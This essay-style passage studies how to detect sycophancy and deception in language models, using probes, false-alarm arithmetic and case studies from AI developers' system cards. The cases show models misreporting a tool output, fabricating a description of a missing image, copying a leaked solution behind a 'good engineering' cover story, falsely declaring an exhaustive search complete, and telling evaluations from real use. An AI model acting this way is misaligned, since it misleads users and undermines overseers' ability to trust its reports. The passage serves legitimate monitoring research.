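The model's own conduct is an obvious subject for such a bias. Suppose training has rewarded a model for saying that it never changes its answers to please people. It will say so whether or not the user hints at the answer they want, and Δ will be zero. Δ will also be zero for an honest model that says the same thing because it's true. Researchers can't make the question neutral by taking the model out of it, just as Quattrone and Tversky couldn't ask their students about someone else's arm in the cold water.

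A developer could count how often the model changes its answers and compare the count with what the model says about how often it does so. The comparison can show that the model's statement is false, but not whether the model represents it as false. An earlier version of the model might lack the bias, but it might also behave differently, so its honest answer about itself could differ too.

Asking another model can also be unreliable if the two models are closely related. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a LessWrong forum post critiquing Anthropic's published tests, points out that the models judging the results came largely from the same family as the model under test, and argues that their agreement may therefore reflect shared assumptions. If two models learned the same flattering description of themselves, one would be a poor check on the other.

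A lie detector could still help here if the model represented the truth about its conduct while denying it. If the bias had kept the model from forming an accurate view, neither method would reveal the problem.

### How many flags would be right

Even a fairly accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when sycophantic answers are uncommon. The main model that Ying and colleagues tested gave sycophantic answers 8.5% of the time. Suppose, for illustration, that a detector catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the other answers. Out of 1,000 answers, 85 are sycophantic, and the detector catches 68 of them. It also flags about 92 of the other 915, so only about 43% of its 160 flags are correct.

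In general, if p is the share of answers that are sycophantic, c the share of those that the detector catches and f the share of other answers that it flags, the proportion of flags that are right is

pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

The same detector's flags therefore become less reliable as a model becomes less sycophantic. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* reports 39% agreement for Llama-3.1-70B and 3.5% for Llama-3.3-70B. If those were the rates of sycophantic answers, about 84% of the detector's flags would be right for the older model and 22% for the newer one. At the 8.5% rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.8% for 90% of the flags to be right.

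Pandey reports that probes trained on users' claims distinguished true from false statements in another task with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 in three models and 0.61 in the smallest, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The next table shows what different AUROCs would mean for a detector that flags 10% of non-sycophantic answers. It assumes that 8.5% of answers are sycophantic and that the probe's readings for the two groups follow bell curves of equal width.

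| AUROC | Sycophantic answers caught | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | 19% | 15% |
| 0.85 | 57% | 35% |
| 0.90 | 70% | 39% |
| 0.93 | 80% | 43% |

The detector in the example would thus need a higher AUROC than any Pandey reports. Pandey thinks a deployed monitor would need an AUROC of roughly 0.9 and few false alarms, and recommends using the signal for research instead. The table may also overstate how well these probes would work, because Pandey's test statements involved no user pressure.

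Researchers could still use a low-compute lie detector to select which answers to check with a neutral run. In the example, this would take 160 extra runs instead of 1,000 and could clear most of the false alarms. It would not catch the 17 sycophantic answers that the detector missed, which might include most of those where the model never retrieved the truth.

### Evidence from inside frontier models

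Most of the internal evidence on sycophancy comes from small open models, but AI developers can look inside their largest models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the company's tests of the model, describes a case where a suspicious internal signal at first led investigators to the wrong explanation. Claude used a software tool on a maths problem whose correct answer was 491. The tool returned 492, but Claude reported that it had returned 491.

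Investigators found features related to deception and wondered whether Claude was deliberately misreporting a tool's result. They traced the computation and found two competing influences. Claude's attention to the tool's output favoured 492, but Claude had already worked out 491 while reading the question, and it reported 491. The investigators saw no sign that an intention to deceive had produced the false report.

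Deception features became active after Claude had written 491. Investigators had also trained a second model to describe Claude's activity in words, and its description at that point included "The assistant is about to complete a deceptive response." Anthropic concludes that Claude recognised the discrepancy only afterwards. A detector applied after the answer would have correctly flagged the report as false, but a developer would have been wrong to treat that flag as proof that Claude had planned to deceive.

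This case also suggests applying a probe to the words that follow an answer. If models sometimes internally represent a statement as false just after writing it, such a probe might catch a sycophantic answer even when the model hadn't retrieved the correct one in time to use it. But this is only one example, and Claude had the correct answer available throughout.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model released in June 2026, describes more systematic monitoring. The company ran probes for dishonesty and other concerns on every transcript during most of the model's later training. It sometimes fixed training problems that the probes revealed, but never trained the model directly on their scores. Training a model against a detector may remove the signal the detector relies on without removing the falsehood.

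Investigators examined the most worrying transcripts with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions. In one transcript, someone asked Mythos 5 about an image that had been replaced with a placeholder. The model described the missing image in detail and showed no confusion, while the tool repeatedly described the model as fabricating. If the tool was right, the model represented the truth while saying something false, and a lie detector could have caught this in a single run.

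In another transcript, Mythos 5 had a coding task whose finished solution was in the project's history. It consulted the solution and justified a matching choice as ordinary engineering. The tool's description was "reasoning that must appear as 'good engineering practice' not just 'matching the grader'". On that reading, the model represented its justification as a cover story. It would then fail Mele's sixth condition, which requires a self-deceiver to mistake biased reasoning for proper reasoning. The justification is also a statement about the model's own conduct, and a neutral run may not help in checking such statements.

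A third case shows that what a model represents internally can be as mistaken as what it says. Someone asked Mythos 5 to search a collection of papers exhaustively, but it made one search, declared that nothing relevant existed and stopped. The tool's descriptions mentioned running out of tokens, although the model had 2.43 million left. A developer could have learned something from them about why the model stopped, but not how many tokens it had left.

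Anthropic warns that this tool can hallucinate. The tool's descriptions show only that the model associates its situation with an idea, not that it is acting on that idea. Researchers would need an ablation to tell whether the model's representation of the truth was outweighed or guided its avoidance of the truth. The cases also can't show how common such mismatches are, because investigators picked them from transcripts that already looked suspicious.

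None of these cases is a sycophantic answer about a fact. The closest is a conversation with a furious writer. In its visible reasoning, the model called the writer's complaints legitimate, while the tool's output described an assistant "caving to pressure". The complaints seem to have been about real drafting errors, so the model may have been both under pressure and right to agree.

### What carries over from small models

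The image case makes it plausible that a frontier model can represent a claim as false while making it, as Pandey argues smaller models can. Chen and colleagues tested only small models, so it is still unknown whether frontier models also fail to retrieve the truth when a user states an opinion. Even if the same pattern holds, the heads and layers involved will differ, so developers would have to find them again in each model.

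Causal tests may also get harder as models grow. Pandey found that averaging out the shared heads changed Mistral-7B's behaviour but did not reliably change that of the 70-billion-parameter models, and suggests that larger models spread the same function over more components. A probe might still detect the truth in such a model, but ablating a few heads would reveal less about how the model uses it.

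A probe calibrated on test conversations could also have a different error rate with real users. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than its predecessor, but also that its internal activity largely distinguishes evaluations from real conversations. The effect on its behaviour has been modest so far, but developers would still need to check the probe on real conversations before relying on its flags.

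Paired runs carry over more easily because they don't depend on finding the right heads or layers. They take more compute with models that reason at length, since the developer has to rerun the whole trace, probably several times, to learn whether the user's remark changed the conclusion. Mirtaheri and Belkin's early probes, which gave some warning before the reasoning began, might help the developer choose which conversations to rerun.
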